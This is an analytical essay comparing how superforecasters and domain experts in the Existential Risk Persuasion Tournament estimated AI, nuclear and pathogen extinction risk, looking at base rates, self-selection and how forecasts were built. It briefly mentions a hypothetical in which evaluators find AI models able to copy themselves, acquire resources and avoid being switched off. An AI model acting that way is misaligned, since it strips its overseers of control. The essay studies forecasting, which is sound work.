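Eighty hours is a lot for a forecasting exercise, but it is only two weeks of full-time work. Many of the concerned participants were safety researchers, so their 31 hours came on top of their earlier work. Years of work might teach things that reading can't. Someone who has spent three years trying and failing to make AI systems behave as intended may give the difficulty of alignment more weight than someone who has only read about it. But colleagues' influence over those years could also explain part of a high estimate.

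FRI also chose skeptics who had given less than 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. This excluded anyone whom the XPT's arguments had already persuaded to go above 1%, so the 11 skeptics may have been unusually hard to persuade. Their extra hours may also reflect temperament. FRI noticed that skeptics were more likely than concerned participants to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, and suggests that they may be more conscientious.

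Even open-minded skeptics would rarely have changed their forecasts much. Someone at 0.1% who expects further study to raise her forecast to 3% should already say 3%. For the same reason, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone at 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. If 11 such people were right about their own chances of changing their minds, about one of them at most would end up above 1%, and in a group this small it could easily be none.

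Still, if the explanation is right, these people are wrong about how studying the question would affect them, and most would become more worried. The study was large enough to detect a big effect of that kind. If skeptics' estimates drifted up or down by a factor of about three over two months for unrelated reasons, a sample of eleven people might not show that studying the question had doubled their estimates, but it would almost certainly show an eightfold rise.

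Smaller effects are harder to detect because the project began soon after the release of GPT-4 and had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate. The news could have raised the skeptics' estimates while the arguments lowered them, or the reverse.

Supporters of this explanation can always reply that the skeptics needed more time. Evidence could count against that claim only if supporters said how much time would be enough.

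### A longer test

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of study from self-selection among researchers, and the same design would work with superforecasters, preferably ones who had never forecast AI risk. Half of them, chosen at random, would study AI risk for 500 hours over a year, while the rest spent the same time on an unrelated topic, such as volcanic eruptions. Both groups would see the same news about AI. Worried experts and skeptics would each choose half of the reading on AI, because if one side chose all of it, the experiment would test persuasion as much as study.

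Everyone would forecast the probability of AI extinction at the start, after every 100 hours, and again a year after the study ends. If too little time on the question explains the gap, the AI group's median should rise from around 0.4% towards 3% while the other group's stays the same. If the AI group's median levels off at 0.5% after 100 hours, more study is unlikely to help. With the same drift as before, about 43 people in each group would give the researchers a good chance of detecting a doubling.

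Researchers could also test understanding more strictly by asking each superforecaster in the AI group to write the strongest case for a 20% risk, then asking worried experts to tell these essays from ones by their own colleagues. If the experts couldn't, and the superforecasters still put the risk below 1%, it would be hard to claim that the superforecasters hadn't understood the arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute has raised the possibility of more intensive collaborations, with more background research and more time together in person. In the meantime, it could compare the XPT forecasts of the ten or so superforecasters who had already spent more than 200 hours on existential risk with those of the other superforecasters. If the ten gave higher estimates, the extra time might not be the reason, since worry may have led them to the subject. Estimates as low as the others' would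 be harder to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters only need more time.

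## Base rates and the presumption that the world changes slowly

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, and new technologies often spread more slowly than their promoters expect, so this habit produces low estimates of AI extinction risk. More study won't raise those estimates much if nothing the forecasters read seems strong enough to justify a much higher number. Experts who think history is a poor guide to machines more capable than people will start higher. If this explains the gap, the two groups could know the same facts, have read the same arguments, and still disagree.

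### From a reference class to a forecast

A superforecaster typically picks a reference class, works out its base rate, and then adjusts for whatever makes the present case different. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with natural plagues. Centuries of records suggest a base rate of about 25% per century, or about 20% for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Medicine is better now than in most of those centuries, so a forecaster who thinks doctors would now stop half of such plagues would lower the figure to 10%. A colleague with more faith in medicine might say 5%, but their estimates stay fairly close because both start from the same historical record.

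XPT teams tried to reason about AI in the same way. In the rationales that Hadshar collected, one team noted the view that killing nearly everyone was very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Another pointed to people's "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions". A third applied the method to AI experts' past predictions and found that they had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" about progress.

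The historical record can also support higher estimates. Some forecasters looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years and reasoned that even a fraction of that improvement would make computers far more powerful within a couple of decades. They assumed that a trend would continue, while their teammates, also relying on the past, assumed that the world would stay much as it is. When the trend is exponential, these assumptions can't both hold for long.

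### How the starting date decides the answer

A simple rule shows how much depends on the choice of reference class. If an event hasn't happened in t years, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next T years at

T/(t + T)

The rule follows from assuming that the event has a fixed but unknown rate λ, and that every value of λ is equally plausible before anyone looks at the record. For a given λ, the chance of t years without the event is e^(−λt). Averaged over all values of λ, this chance is proportional to 1/t, and the chance of t + T years without the event is proportional to 1/(t + T). Dividing the second by the first gives t/(t + T), the chance that another T years will pass without the event. The chance that it happens within those T years is therefore T/(t + T).

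For extinction by 2100, T is 78. The value of t depends on when the forecaster starts the clock.

| Start of the clock | Years to 2022 | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.03% |
| Beginning of farming | 12,000 | 0.6% |
| Industrial Revolution | 262 | 23% |
| First nuclear weapons | 77 | 50% |

Humanity has survived all four periods, so forecasters can't tell from that record which row to use. They would have to start counting around 500 BC to get the experts' 3%, or more than 20,000 years ago to get the superforecasters' 0.38%, and neither date has anything to do with AI.

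Counting births instead of years changes the answer again. About 117 billion people have been born, according to the Population Reference Bureau. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another 10 billion would be born by 2100, and the same rule gives about an 8% chance of extinction by then. This reasoning is close to the Doomsday Argument, in which a person treats herself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Williams reports that some XPT participants used that argument to estimate how many people are still to be born.

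The rule's assumptions are also questionable. It treats every rate as equally plausible, which gives a lot of weight to high ones. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, favours lower rates and would cut the 50% to about 30% and the 0.03% to about 0.01%.

Assuming a fixed rate is a more serious problem for AI. The chance that a superhuman machine would kill everyone was zero in the Stone Age and in 1945, because no such machine existed. Years without one provide almost no evidence about the danger of having one. If the forecaster counts from the day such a machine first runs, t is zero and the rule makes extinction certain, which is absurd. So neither the 0.03% nor the 50% measures the danger from such a machine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject estimates of AI extinction risk as a basis for policy.

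### What the survival record does show

Humanity's long survival is good evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which humans have faced throughout their history. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to set an upper limit on the natural risk. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, a species would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 87,000, it would have about a 10% chance. They concluded that the true yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over 78 years, these limits correspond to a total extinction risk of about 0.6% and 0.09%.

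The paper stresses that its result offers no such reassurance about risks our ancestors didn't face. The same calculation for the nuclear age rules out very little. Even with a 3% chance of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving to 2022.

The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about 90 times their median of 0.0043% for extinction from natural causes. It was also about 15 times what the rule gives for 300,000 years of survival. A base rate may have pulled their estimates down, but they ended up far above the one based on human survival so far.

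Their answers about the more distant future fit this. Williams reports that the superforecasters' median year for human extinction was 15,000 and the experts' was 6261. The rule gives humanity, which has survived for 300,000 years, even odds of lasting another 300,000. If the yearly risk were constant, a median of 15,000 would imply a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100, and a median of 6261 would imply 1.3%. The superforecasters gave 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100, more than twice the constant-risk figure, and the experts gave 6%, nearly five times theirs. Both groups therefore expected this century to be more dangerous than average. XPT teams argued about whether humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk will fall.

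### Survivorship

A further objection to using survival as evidence is that nobody could have observed anything else. If civilisations on a thousand planets developed nuclear weapons and the weapons destroyed 500 of them within 77 years, historians on the other 500 planets would all find an unbroken record of survival. If the weapons destroyed only ten, historians on the other 990 planets would find the same record. A historian therefore can't tell from the record alone whether the risk was low or her planet was lucky.

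One reply is that her own existence is evidence for the safer case. A given civilisation is about twice as likely to have any historians left in that case, so finding herself alive should double the odds she gives it. Seeing some other planet survive would change her odds by the same amount. But philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence in this way.

The objection is weaker against the limit on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and concluded that it was unlikely to affect their bounds. If natural extinction were common, most people who survived to ask the question would live early in their species' history, not 200,000 years into it. This argument fails if a species needs about that long to produce anyone who can ask. The limits are also consistent with how often other mammal species die out, which is a separate check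 because people can find the fossils of species that didn't survive.

Smaller disasters also provide evidence about extinction risk, because people survive to record them. A technology that repeatedly came close to killing everyone would presumably kill a tenth of humanity even more often. This evidence can help estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or pathogens, which have a history of accidents and near misses, but it can't yet help much with machines that surpass people at everything.

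### Rival reference classes

Rosenberg and colleagues list precedents that participants in the adversarial collaboration raised, including the Industrial Revolution, the Y2K scare, and the species that died out after humans arrived. These precedents lead to very different starting estimates of the risk.

Predictions of technological doom have a poor record. Before 2000, some people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would bring down power grids and banks, but little happened. The skeptic called Blake cited this scare, known as Y2K, as an example of theories that had little bearing on reality. The example is ambiguous, since programmers had spent years fixing the software, partly because of the warnings. The record also suffers from survivorship bias. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but no one would be alive to record a correct one, so only the failed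 predictions of smaller disasters are informative.

Earlier technologies are another candidate, although none of them could make its own plans. Laplace's rule of succession, a version of T/(t + T) for separate cases instead of years, puts the chance that the next case will be the first disaster at 1/(n + 2) after n cases without one. With 31 earlier technologies, this gives the experts' 3%. With 261, it gives the superforecasters' 0.38%. Someone who compares AI only with the greatest inventions, such as fire, farming, writing and electricity, will therefore get a higher number than someone who also counts the telegraph and the microwave oven.

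The concerned participants preferred to compare AI with a more capable species. When humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out, often without anyone intending it. Unlike the other precedents, this one involves a difference in intelligence. But people design AI, test it and decide where to deploy it, and mammoths had no such control over humans. Plenty of less capable species, such as rats and raccoons, have also done well among people. Gorillas may be a better comparison than mammoths, because they still exist but their future depends on human decisions. Under the XPT's definitions, a similar fate for humanity would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe.

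A forecaster can combine several reference classes. Suppose the species comparison implied a 25% chance of extinction (an invented figure) and the 300,000-year record implied 0.03%. A forecaster who gave the species comparison a weight of 12% and the record the rest would arrive at 3%, while one who gave the species comparison 1.4% would arrive at 0.38%. Both would think the species comparison was probably wrong, but their estimates would differ by a factor of eight.

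Wesley, a concerned participant, argued that the different priors implied by different reference classes should at least cast doubt on "extremely confident starting points". This counts most against the lowest estimates, because a superforecaster who puts the risk at one in five million must be almost sure that none of the alarming comparisons applies.

### What the skeptics and the concerned group found extraordinary

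Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many disagreements in the adversarial collaboration came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was that AI would kill everyone after humanity had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would continue to survive alongside something smarter than they are.

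The skeptics assumed that large changes take a long time. One skeptic, Ash, argued that any new technology widely available in 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023. Virtual reality might qualify, but robots that can do human tasks would not. Blake pointed out that old technologies tend to persist because people are attached to them.

The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," Blake said, unless the theory had a basis in something like mathematics. This left the groups far apart on how much a theoretical solution to alignment would matter. FRI asked them to suppose that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on such a solution. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. It would have cut the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but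 it wouldn't have changed the skeptics' median.

A practical demonstration would have affected the skeptics much more. They gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. They were willing to change their minds, but they wanted to see the danger first, which is sensible only for risks that give warning.

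Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the groups' attitudes to theory showed. One suspected the concerned participants of special pleading unless they also trusted theoretical arguments on other subjects. Another thought they had to rely on theory because nobody has built a machine smarter than people or a supply chain that runs without them. On this view, a skeptic can point to the past, but anyone who expects a break with it has to explain how it would happen. A third reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them.

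The third reader is right that a claim isn't more likely to be true because it is harder to argue for. But the rate at which long arguments fail is itself a base rate, and estimating it raises the same problem of choosing which cases to count. FRI wants to test whether people who trust theory on AI also trust it on other topics, and whether they forecast better or worse.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

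If the skeptics mainly expected change to be slow, their forecasts should have been closer to the concerned group's over a longer period. This was true of FRI's thousand-year question, which covered a wider set of bad outcomes (extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10). The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, though the two groups expected these outcomes at different times.

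| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The 40% and 30% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the medians for the three periods gives 39% for the concerned group and about 40% for the skeptics, which would leave no gap. The two methods can disagree because medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100%. Each group had only 11 people, so it isn't worth choosing between the methods.

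The first row helps to separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about extinction. The groups finished 5.3 apart in log-odds on existential catastrophe by 2100, 1.9 apart on the wider set of outcomes by the same date, and 0.4 apart on that wider set over the full thousand years. Widening the outcomes therefore removed more than twice as much of the gap as lengthening the period did. The split might have differed if FRI had lengthened the period first, but the groups' other answers for 2100 also suggest that extinction was the main point of disagreement.

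| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI makes average well-being very low | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The concerned group's probability that AI would deliberately kill everyone was 600 times the skeptics', but the skeptics gave twice as high a probability to misery from the misuse of AI. The skeptics were also five times as likely to expect that people would build powerful AI and then hold it back, because of its cost or a collective decision.

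The groups still disagreed widely about timing. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The skeptics also expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, so the median skeptic thought humans would stay in charge for centuries after that.

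In their rationales and follow-up calls, skeptics said that a "long tail" of important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also said that machines that think well may be slow to acquire the physical skills they would need to control resources, and that AI could run short of useful training data or remain a tool like the internet instead of an agent with its own aims. One skeptic, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

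Some participants didn't regard displacement as bad, and some skeptics thought that humans and AI might gradually merge, so the skeptics weren't simply expecting the same disaster four centuries later. The pattern may also be weaker among XPT participants, whom FRI didn't choose for their disagreement.

### Multiplying the steps

Many skeptics argued that extinction would take a long chain of uncertain events, and three named this as their main disagreement with the concerned side. Teshi, a concerned participant, called their method "default-success", which means listing everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying the probabilities. Teshi and many others on the concerned side used "default-failure", which multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive.

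The choice between these methods can matter more than any of the probabilities. Suppose four safeguards each have an independent 30% chance of failing. If extinction requires all four to fail, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If survival requires all four to work, the probability of survival is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the probability of extinction is 76%. Two people could agree on the failure rates and still give estimates almost a hundredfold apart, because they disagree about what happens when only some of the safeguards work.

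Multiplying the safeguards' individual chances of failure also gives the wrong answer when failures have a common cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be much more capable than expected, in which case each of four safeguards has an 80% chance of failing. Otherwise, each has about a 9% chance. Each safeguard's overall chance of failure is still 30%, but the chance that all four fail is 12%, rather than the 0.8% that multiplying gives. Each failure makes it more likely that AI is much more capable than expected. If all the earlier safeguards have failed, the chance of failure is therefore 66% for the second, 78% for the third and 80% for the fourth.

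A careful forecaster would use those higher numbers, but it is hard to imagine having already been wrong three times. That may be why the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave a higher probability to all his premises being true than their step-by-step answers implied.

Correlation weakens the default-failure calculation too. With the same numbers, it raises the chance that all four safeguards work from 24% to 49%, which lowers the pessimist's estimate of extinction from 76% to 51%. Accounting for common causes therefore brings the two methods' estimates closer together, though not very close.

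A forecaster who follows a single chain may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. XPT teams mentioned engineered pathogens, nuclear war, nanobots, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet. Five separate routes with a probability of 0.8% each would add up to about 4%. The total would be lower if the routes shared early steps, and most of them do, because nearly all require someone to build a dangerous AI first.

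Detailed stories can cause the opposite error. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters about a possible break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, and another estimated the probability of a break for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, even though a break following an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion made the break easier to picture. The AI researchers who gave extinction through loss of control of AI twice the probability of extinction through AI in general may have made the same mistake.

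Pascal, a concerned participant, listed among the skeptics' best arguments that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. Blake suspected that the concerned group was prone to relying on such stories, because its members seemed to find catastrophic futures much easier to imagine than benign ones. But some concerned people didn't tell one. Teshi, who put the risk at around 60%, didn't claim that any particular chain of events was likely, only that people would lose control to a much more capable system by default. Distrust of detailed stories doesn't answer that argument, because it has few details. Its weak point is the assumption that loss of control is the default.

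### A habit learned on short questions

Short tournament questions may select forecasters who expect little change, and may also teach forecasters to expect it. In one comparison of forecasters' accuracy that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has only a 0.6% chance of happening in that time, so a forecaster who ignored it would almost always seem right. Over 78 years, the same event has a 54% chance. Superforecasters know this arithmetic, but their training gave them much less practice at judging whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.01%, or whether it is about to rise.

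Tetlock and colleagues found in 2023 that, on at least some kinds of political question, experts predicted events up to 25 years ahead more accurately than simple extrapolation from base rates did, though much less accurately than they predicted events within two years. Knowledge of a subject can therefore improve on a base rate even that far ahead. But the study covered slow-moving political variables, and 25 years is only a third of the way to 2100.

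The superforecasters' benchmark forecasts showed that the presumption of slow change has so far been a poor guide to progress in AI itself. This is a reason to expect capable AI sooner than the superforecasters did in 2022, but a weaker reason to expect companies, armies and governments to hand over control to AI sooner, because they can take decades to adopt a technology that already works.

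## Nuclear, biological and climate risk as a comparison

The XPT's other risks can serve as a rough control, because some explanations for the gap on AI also predict gaps on those risks. If superforecasters presume that the world changes slowly, that should lower their estimates of any unprecedented disaster, including a nuclear war or an engineered virus. If worried people tend to go into the study of existential risk, experts should give high estimates in every field. But if AI experts are worried because of something they know about machine learning, the gap should appear only on AI, since nuclear and biological experts have no such reason to differ from superforecasters.

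### The medians for 2100

The AI medians below come from Hadshar. The nuclear medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the all-cause totals from its announcement of the tournament. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the pathogen medians. The experts are specialists in the risk in question, except in the two all-cause rows, which cover experts from every field. The last three columns are calculated from the medians.

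| Outcome by 2100 | Cause | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points | Gap in natural log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.62 | 2.1 |
| Extinction | Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| Extinction | Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| Extinction | Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 | 0.008 | 1.7 |
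| Extinction | All causes | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Catastrophe | AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 | 9.87 | 1.8 |
| Catastrophe | Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Catastrophe | Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Catastrophe | Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| Catastrophe | All causes | 20% | 9% | 2 | 11 | 0.9 |

The pathogen figures are the least reliable. FRI asked these questions only in surveys before and after the main tournament, because it worried that participants might come up with dangerous ideas while discussing them. The surveys didn't require participants to give reasons, and only seven biological experts completed the later one, so the experts' 1% for engineered pathogens is the median of seven answers. By comparison, thirteen nuclear experts answered the nuclear questions.

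In percentage points, the gap between experts and superforecasters is wider for AI than for any other single cause. As a ratio, the gap for AI extinction risk is about the same as the nuclear one and far smaller than the one for engineered pathogens. Whether AI or engineered pathogens seems to need a special explanation therefore depends on the measure.

The gap in percentage points is widest for AI partly because superforecasters, like experts, thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. If experts had given exactly eight times the superforecasters' figure for every cause, the gap would still have been largest for AI.

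For catastrophe, though, AI has the widest gap on either measure. Suppose the nuclear gap is how far apart experts and superforecasters would be on any risk, for reasons unrelated to AI. Subtracting it in log-odds leaves about 60% of the AI gap for catastrophe, but only about 4% for extinction. Subtracting the gap for engineered pathogens instead leaves about a quarter of the AI gap for catastrophe and none for extinction. These data alone therefore aren't enough to determine how much of the disagreement is specific to AI.

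### Killing a tenth of humanity and killing everyone

The gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction risk is almost the same size for nuclear weapons as for AI, but the two gaps have different sources. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

| Cause | Ratio of experts to superforecasters on catastrophe | Catastrophes ending in extinction, experts | Catastrophes ending in extinction, superforecasters | Ratio between these shares |
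|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 25% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2.0 | 7% | 1.9% | 3.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 33% | 1.3% | 27 |

Multiplying the two ratios in each row gives the ratio for extinction. On a logarithmic scale, about five sixths of the AI gap comes from disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen. For nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, about two thirds or more of the gap comes from disagreement about whether anyone would survive one.

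The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear war. Some XPT forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody has been able to test the models of nuclear winter. One team noted that most nuclear winter research seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the other way round. Forecasters also pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and would probably spare remote islands and the Arctic tundra.

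An explanation of the nuclear gap could therefore focus on why the two groups disagreed about whether anyone would survive a nuclear catastrophe, while an explanation of the AI gap mainly has to show why experts thought AI was nearly six times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as superforecasters did.

### Smaller disasters

For nuclear weapons, the gap between experts and superforecasters widens as the disaster gets worse. Four experts gave a median probability of 4.5% that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and superforecasters gave 4%. The experts' figure was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe by the same date, and 20 times theirs for extinction.

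Engineered pathogens follow the same pattern. The experts put the chance of one killing more than 1% of humanity at 10.25%, about two and a half times the superforecasters' 4%. The ratio rises to nearly four for a pathogen killing a tenth of humanity and to 100 for extinction. On AI, superforecasters even gave a higher probability than experts did for the much smaller disaster in LEAP's survey.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on some questions. They expected more nuclear warheads and more nuclear-armed countries. According to Williams, they also expected slightly more laboratory leaks that kill over 1,000 people by 2050 (0.68, compared with the biological experts' 0.5). They expected about 0.19 biological attacks in total that kill over 100,000 people by then, while the experts' median was zero.

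Oddly, the same experts gave a 1% chance of an engineered pathogen causing extinction by 2100. The later date could partly explain this. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Or the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. In that case, some of the biological gap would actually be disagreement about AI, and pathogens would be a poor control. Nuclear risk has a similar problem, since XPT teams were also unsure how transformative AI would affect it.

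### Risks with a long record

The XPT had no question about extinction from climate change, so only shorter-run climate forecasts can be compared. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about how much the planet would warm. The experts were more optimistic about climate technology, so knowing a field well evidently doesn't always make people more pessimistic about it.

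Astral Codex Ten concludes that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, and disagreed only about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. Their forecasts of warming fit this pattern well. So do their forecasts of how many times the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, which both groups mostly extrapolated from the past.

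Natural pandemics fit the pattern less well. Several XPT teams estimated a base rate of 20–24% for a natural pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. After allowing for better medicine, the experts forecast 8.14% and the superforecasters 3.63%. Both are reasonable readings of the record, but the experts' figure is more than twice the superforecasters', a ratio no smaller than the one for nuclear catastrophe, which has never happened. The groups agreed much more closely about a natural pathogen killing a tenth of humanity within five years, although it is unclear whether any has done so in recorded history.

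A long record may help most when it supports a particular number, which the nuclear record doesn't. The most common base rate for nuclear catastrophe among XPT forecasters was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than the tenth of humanity that counts as a catastrophe. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years, and some left out the Second World War as too unusual to learn from. One team found that these choices changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

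Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three", by which an event that hasn't happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For 77 years, that limit is about 4% a year. It would allow a 95% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100, so it rules out very little. Others counted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guessed how likely each had been to end in war.

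### Experts outside their own field

If specialist knowledge makes experts worry, specialists should give higher estimates than experts in other fields. The nuclear questions allow this comparison, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports each group's forecasts separately.

| Group | Respondents (catastrophe, extinction) | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
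| Nuclear experts | 13, 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15, 14 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Experts in other fields | 45, 44 | 8% | 0.19% |
| Superforecasters | 88, 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| Public | 478, 478 | 10% | 2% |

Experts in other fields, who had no special knowledge of nuclear weapons, gave the same median for nuclear catastrophe as the nuclear experts, twice the superforecasters' median. Specialist knowledge can't explain why these non-specialists differed from the superforecasters. It may have mattered more for extinction, where the non-specialists were about midway between the superforecasters and the nuclear experts on a logarithmic scale. But there were only 13 nuclear experts, so a few different recruits could have changed this result.

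The equivalent figures for AI would be more useful, but Hadshar gives AI forecasts only for AI experts and superforecasters. Indirect signs suggest that other experts were worried about AI too. The median across all 80 experts, only 32 of whom were AI specialists, was 6% for extinction from all causes. No group of experts put nuclear extinction above 0.7%, and the biological experts put extinction from pathogens at about 1%. Something else has to account for most of the 6%, and AI is the obvious candidate. This inference is shaky, because people's estimates for separate risks needn't add up to their estimate of the total. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to less than half of their 1% estimate of the total.

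Williams also reports that every group, including experts outside the relevant field, thought biological risks were less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons. But this doesn't fit the specialists' own medians, which were 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons.

Since FRI has published the individual forecasts, anyone could calculate the median AI extinction risk given by nuclear, biological and climate experts. A median near the AI experts' 3% would suggest that the gap has little to do with knowledge of AI. Specialist knowledge, or worry specific to AI, would be a much better explanation if the median were near the superforecasters' 0.4%.

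### People who rated every risk high

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' estimates of the risks from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons were highly correlated. This suggests that people disagree partly because of something broader than their views on AI, such as how fragile they think civilisation is or how willing they are to give very small probabilities.

Part of the correlation could come from pooling experts with superforecasters. Experts gave higher medians for almost every risk, so the pooled forecasts would be correlated even if AI and nuclear forecasts were unrelated within each group. Computing the correlation separately for each group would show whether the superforecasters most worried about AI were also the most worried about nuclear war, and whether the same was true of experts.

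The correlation also means that the gaps on different risks are not independent evidence. Different experts forecast each risk, but the superforecasters are nearly the same people for all of them. If they habitually give probabilities that are too low, that habit could produce the gaps on AI, nuclear and biological risk.

### How each explanation fares

The gap widens as outcomes become less likely, which gives some support to the answer-format explanation, since it predicts the most trouble with the smallest probabilities. The problem is easy to see in the public's answers, where the median for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030 and still 1% by 2050, as though 1% were the smallest number available. Specialists gave lower figures, with nuclear experts at 0.02% for 2030 and biological experts at 0.01% for extinction from natural pathogens by 2100.

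The biological experts lowered that last figure about tenfold between the two surveys, while their estimate for engineered pathogens rose slightly. Superforecasters lowered both about tenfold, so the gap on engineered pathogens grew roughly tenfold. Participants were not supposed to discuss the question during the tournament. If the experts had only learned to write smaller numbers, both of their estimates should have fallen. Format also explains little of the gap on AI catastrophe, where the two estimates, 12% and 2%, are both ordinary percentages.

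Missing incentives look less important. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability that natural pathogens would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, even though nobody can score that forecast in time either. So a lack of feedback doesn't create a disagreement by itself, but it could widen an existing one, which would affect AI forecasts more than forecasts about natural disease.

Self-selection could explain why experts of every kind gave higher estimates of nuclear catastrophe than superforecasters did. FRI's team told a reader of Williams's post that it would expect the XPT's biological experts to be more worried about catastrophe than people at a global health security conference.

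The sizes of the gaps fit the selection model less well. In that model, a filter of a given strength produces a wider gap where beliefs are more scattered. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum analysis of the XPT data, converted everyone's forecasts into yearly risks and left out answers of zero. For AI extinction, the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th, compared with 5,760 times for nuclear extinction. Equally strong filters should have produced a much wider gap on AI than on nuclear weapons, but the ratio of expert to superforecaster forecasts is nearly the same for both kinds of extinction. This is only mild evidence against selection, because much of the extra scatter on AI may be among tiny probabilities, where differences have little effect on anyone's choice of career.

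Shared beliefs could also produce gaps on several risks at once, since many of the experts, across fields, had ties to effective altruism. But the experts didn't simply copy the movement's best-known estimates. Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century, and the nuclear experts gave more than five times that for extinction, which is only one form of existential catastrophe. Ord's figures were 10% for AI and 3.3% for biological risk, and the experts in those fields gave about a third of each.

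Nuclear catastrophe gives the least support to specialist knowledge as an explanation, because specialists and other experts agreed about it. Specialist knowledge could still matter for AI, since governments and the public have argued about nuclear war for decades, while far fewer people had studied advanced AI by 2022.

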